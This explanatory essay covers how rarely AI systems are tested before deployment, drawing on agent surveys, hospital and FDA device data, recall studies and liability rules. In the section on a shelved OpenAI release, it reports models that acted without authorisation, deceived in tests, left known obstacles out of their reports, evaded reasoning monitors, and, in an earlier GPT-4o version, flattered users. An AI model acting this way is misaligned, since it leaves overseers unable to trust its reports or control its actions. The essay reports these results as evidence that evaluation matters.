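Between April and November 2025, *Measuring Agents in Production* surveyed 306 people who build AI agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 20 teams, 15 (75%) had no benchmark, not even one of their own. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, and most of that evidence arrives only after people have started using the agent.

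About 23 of the study's only 31 survey respondents on this question said they used human checking to evaluate their deployed agents. This is the source of the study's other well-known figure, that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Respondents could choose several methods, though, so their answers don't show which one they relied on most. Just over half also used an AI grader, and 42% used fixed rules.

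Human checking is a form of evaluation. An engineer who must approve each repair an AI system proposes examines every output, which no benchmark does. But the engineer's decisions give a failure rate only if someone records them, and they can't show how the next model will behave until it is deployed.

The 20 teams are not a random sample. The researchers started with large technology companies in their professional network, most teams were in the Americas, and all had an agent good enough to put in front of users. Companies with less expertise may well test less. Even with a random sample of 20, the true share could be between about 53% and 89%. The researchers also didn't count how many teams had tried to attack their own agents. The teams said they put correctness ahead of security and mostly relied on limits such as read-only access, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential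 data.

### What developers publish about their agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, rather than one for the underlying model. Developers had published capability benchmark scores for nine agents, so they were more willing to report capability results than safety results.

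These figures count only what companies published, so they miss tests that were run but not disclosed. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, had an outside firm try to break into its product but released neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. Companies with good results had a reason to send them, so the lack of substantive comments is weak evidence that tests were not run.

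### Hospitals that test their predictive models

In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues used the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey and found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, for purposes such as identifying high-risk patients. According to Healthcare Dive, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

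A US government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, reports higher rates, with 80% of the hospitals using such models testing them for accuracy in 2023 and 82% in 2024. These rates are higher mostly because the brief includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The share that tested all or most of their models in 2023 was 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, very close to the figures from Nong and colleagues. By 2024 these shares had risen to 71% and 57%.

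Another 15% of respondents in 2024 did not know whether their hospital tested for accuracy, which leaves about 3% who said that it tested none of its models. The true share is probably higher, partly because only 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for the kinds of hospital that tend not to respond, but weighting can't correct for the reluctance of respondents, usually chief information officers, to report that they skipped a safety check. A "yes" could also mean anything from a quick look at 20 patient records to a silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham.

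Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used models from their records supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Richer hospitals and members of larger groups also tested more. Local testing was therefore less common where hospitals knew less about how their models worked and had less money to evaluate them.

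### Medical devices without a clinical study

The largest set of documented skipped evaluations comes from medical devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public summaries of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that none had been done for 218 (24%), and didn't mention whether one had been done for the other 180.

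The maker of a device without a clinical study may still have tested it in a laboratory, and the law usually requires little more. Of the 903 devices, 97% reached the market as equivalents of existing products, the same route used for the Therac-25.

A stricter definition of testing gives a far lower count. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 devices to a registered trial, and only three of those trials mainly measured whether patients did better. The title slightly overstates this finding, because the researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and could have missed a trial that no summary mentions.

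### Recalls of devices with and without studies

Comparing these filings with the FDA's recall records also gives a rough test of whether omitting evaluations is associated with harm. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product that is faulty or breaks the rules.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. After adjustment for medical specialty, clearance period and type of manufacturer, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Recall was more strongly associated with having a publicly traded manufacturer (odds ratio 5.9).

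*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) models the time from authorisation to recall for the 903 devices in the earlier study. The last column below gives the model's estimate for one typical kind of device, a North American radiology machine with both hardware and software and no reported problems. Brackets show 95% credible intervals.

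| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| None done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

Before adjustment, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, a gap too large to attribute to chance. After adjustment, their estimated risk was only about a third higher. For devices whose summaries did not mention a study, the adjusted hazard ratio (the relative rate of recall at any moment) was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference. Ren and colleagues still call this an association because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

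Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from other differences between the devices. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of those that are software alone. Devices with hardware have more parts that can fail, and a clinical study of the software wouldn't catch hardware faults. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, so their estimate of 2.8 may be too high.

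But the adjusted figures from Ren and colleagues may be too low, because their model also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If a missing study lets a fault through, and complaints about the fault lead to a recall, adjusting for those complaints removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Their statistical method is also designed to shrink weak effects towards zero.

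Neither study adjusted for how many copies of a device were in use. Users are more likely to find a fault in a scanner installed in 2,000 hospitals than in one installed in only 20, which might explain why listed companies, with 53% of the devices, had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may also contribute. The two studies drew on largely the same list of devices, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

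Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because some follow an injury and others follow a defect that hurt nobody. But of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues found, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which are the faults a clinical study is most likely to detect.

If the missing studies explained the whole raw difference in recall rates, studying the 398 devices without a reported study would have cut their recalls from 30 to about 10. Studies could therefore have prevented at most around 20 of the 43 recalls. A missing study is a reason to look harder at a device, but it is a poor predictor of whether that device will be recalled, since 92% of the 398 had no recall.

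### Why careful companies can report more failures

A company that looks for failures will find more of them than one that doesn't, and this detection bias can make good practice look harmful. A clear example comes from Sinch, which sells customer-messaging software and surveyed 2,527 business decision-makers in ten countries for *The AI Production Paradox* (2026). Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that, among respondents whose firms had deployed a customer-facing AI agent, 74% said the firm had later withdrawn or shut one down. The figure was 81% among firms that described their safeguards as fully mature.

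Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, says in ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* that "The most advanced organizations aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner". Careful firms could withdraw more agents than careless ones even if fewer of their agents are faulty, because they notice more of the faults. Suppose 50 of 100 careful firms and 80 of 100 careless firms each have an agent with a serious fault, and firms withdraw the agents whose faults they notice. If the careful firms notice 90% of their faults, 45 of them withdraw an agent. If the careless firms notice half, 40 do.

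Sinch's data can't show that this happened. Firms with mature safeguards may simply run more agents, which gives them more chances to withdraw one. Respondents also graded their own safeguards. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it benefits from the message that safeguards alone are not enough.

The same bias probably affects other counts. Staufer and colleagues found public information on all eight of their safety topics for only one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code is also one of the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns. In the recall studies, the bias could work in either direction. For example, manufacturers that run clinical studies may also watch their products more closely afterwards and recall them more readily. If so, the raw figures understate the benefit of the studies.

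### A release that testing stopped

Surveys and recall records cannot measure the harm that a test prevented, because an unreleased product has not harmed any customers. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it had shelved the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor.

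The model's unauthorised actions and inaccurate reports were both behavioural faults. OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, but this time behavioural results were enough to stop a launch.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, only seven weeks after it shelved the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described the decision as a way to gain time to meet its safety criteria. Although the test results stopped the earlier version's release, the replacement reached the market with some weaknesses of the same kind. It omitted known obstacles from its reports more often and, in some tests, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according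 to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz.

### Reasons for skipping a test

Often no ready-made test fits the system being deployed. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* builds voice agents that use each client's own tools and local phrasing, so a benchmark for one client would be of little use for the next. In regulated fields, where companies can't share data, two teams spent months collecting and labelling examples. Building a test is easier for a deployer that keeps records. Of the five teams that built a benchmark, four made it from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

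Some results also take a long time to arrive. A programmer can run an agent's code within seconds and see whether it works, but a team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of a mistake only when a claim loses money or a patient's treatment is late. The team can test sooner by giving the agent old cases with known outcomes.

Companies also trust tests that others have done. Nearly all the agents in the index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When a business builds an agent on HubSpot's platform, which uses OpenAI's models, three companies contribute to the agent, and each can reasonably believe that another has dealt with the risk.

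Financial incentives may also favour speed. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in medical AI pay for regulatory clearance more than for proof that patients benefit, and that insurers cover cleared devices with or without that proof. A trial then brings little immediate return for the time and money it takes, and it might produce a bad result. The researchers base this argument on how the market works and did not measure how much each pressure matters.

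Finally, people often don't think of a small change as a release. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* retells two such cases from Leeron Walter, a vice president at the monitoring company Teramind. At a large American retailer, an employee used AI to automate customer emails, and an error in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. At an electronics company, a mistaken prompt put an 85% discount on a leading product for three hours, and more than 700 people ordered it. Walter named neither company, so the details are hard to check, and Teramind has a commercial interest in such stories. If the details are right, sending the emails to ten colleagues first would probably have exposed the retailer's mistake.

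### When lighter testing makes sense

Testing costs money too, and for some systems a long evaluation isn't worth it. Suppose the airline gives its staff an assistant that drafts 400 replies a day. If 5% of the drafts are wrong and an employee needs three minutes to correct each one, corrections take an hour a day. An evaluation that took 80 hours and halved the errors would need 160 working days to save the time spent on it, and the airline might have changed models by then.

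A refund agent that overpaid by $200 on 1% of its 1,000 daily requests would cost the company $2,000 a day. An $8,000 evaluation that halved those errors would pay for itself in eight days.

Many of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* already release agents to their own employees first, where mistakes do less harm and experts are close by. One team's agent investigates faults in live software but can only write a report for an engineer. Of the surveyed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An airline could start by testing its drafting assistant on 20 ordinary requests and checking its permissions, then learn the rest from employees' corrections.

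This argument depends on someone noticing the errors, and a wrong draft does little harm only as long as employees keep reading the drafts carefully. Even a reversible error can take a lot of work to put right. The electronics company corrected its price within three hours, but its customer-service staff then spent weeks dealing with the consequences.

Who bears the harm from an error also matters. A shopper wrongly flagged by Rite Aid's cameras could lose a great deal, while the company lost almost nothing. A company that considers only its own losses will test too little when its errors also harm other people, which is the main argument for holding companies responsible for that harm.

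### Who has to answer

Business leaders disagree about who is responsible for a serious AI error. In a Wharton survey of more than 1,000 leaders, reported by Entrepreneur, about a quarter blamed the employee using the tool, another quarter that employee's manager, a similar share the company's risk team, and about 10% the vendor.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its website chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the discount after booking. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was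 accurate.

The decision against Air Canada holds the deployer responsible, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it did not establish what the airline had tested. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. That would pay for only a few hours of a tester's time, so a single claim of this size gives a company little financial reason to test. A company would have a financial reason if thousands of customers received the same wrong answer.

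The European Union's AI Act imposes duties before anyone is harmed, and most of its testing duties fall on developers. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Developers of "high-risk" systems must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. These systems include those that decide who receives public benefits, as Michigan's did, and many medical devices.

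Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor its operation. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effect on people's rights before first use. A deployer that substantially changes a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties. The airline's refund agent would probably not be on the high-risk list, in which case the Act would not require the airline to test it.

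The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, applied its high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, or from August 2, 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

The nearest deadline in the United States is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments apply to these six companies as developers and don't cover deployers. An airline that rents a model from one of them will still have to decide whether to test its refund agent, although American regulators can require a deployer to test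 after the fact, as the FTC did with Rite Aid.
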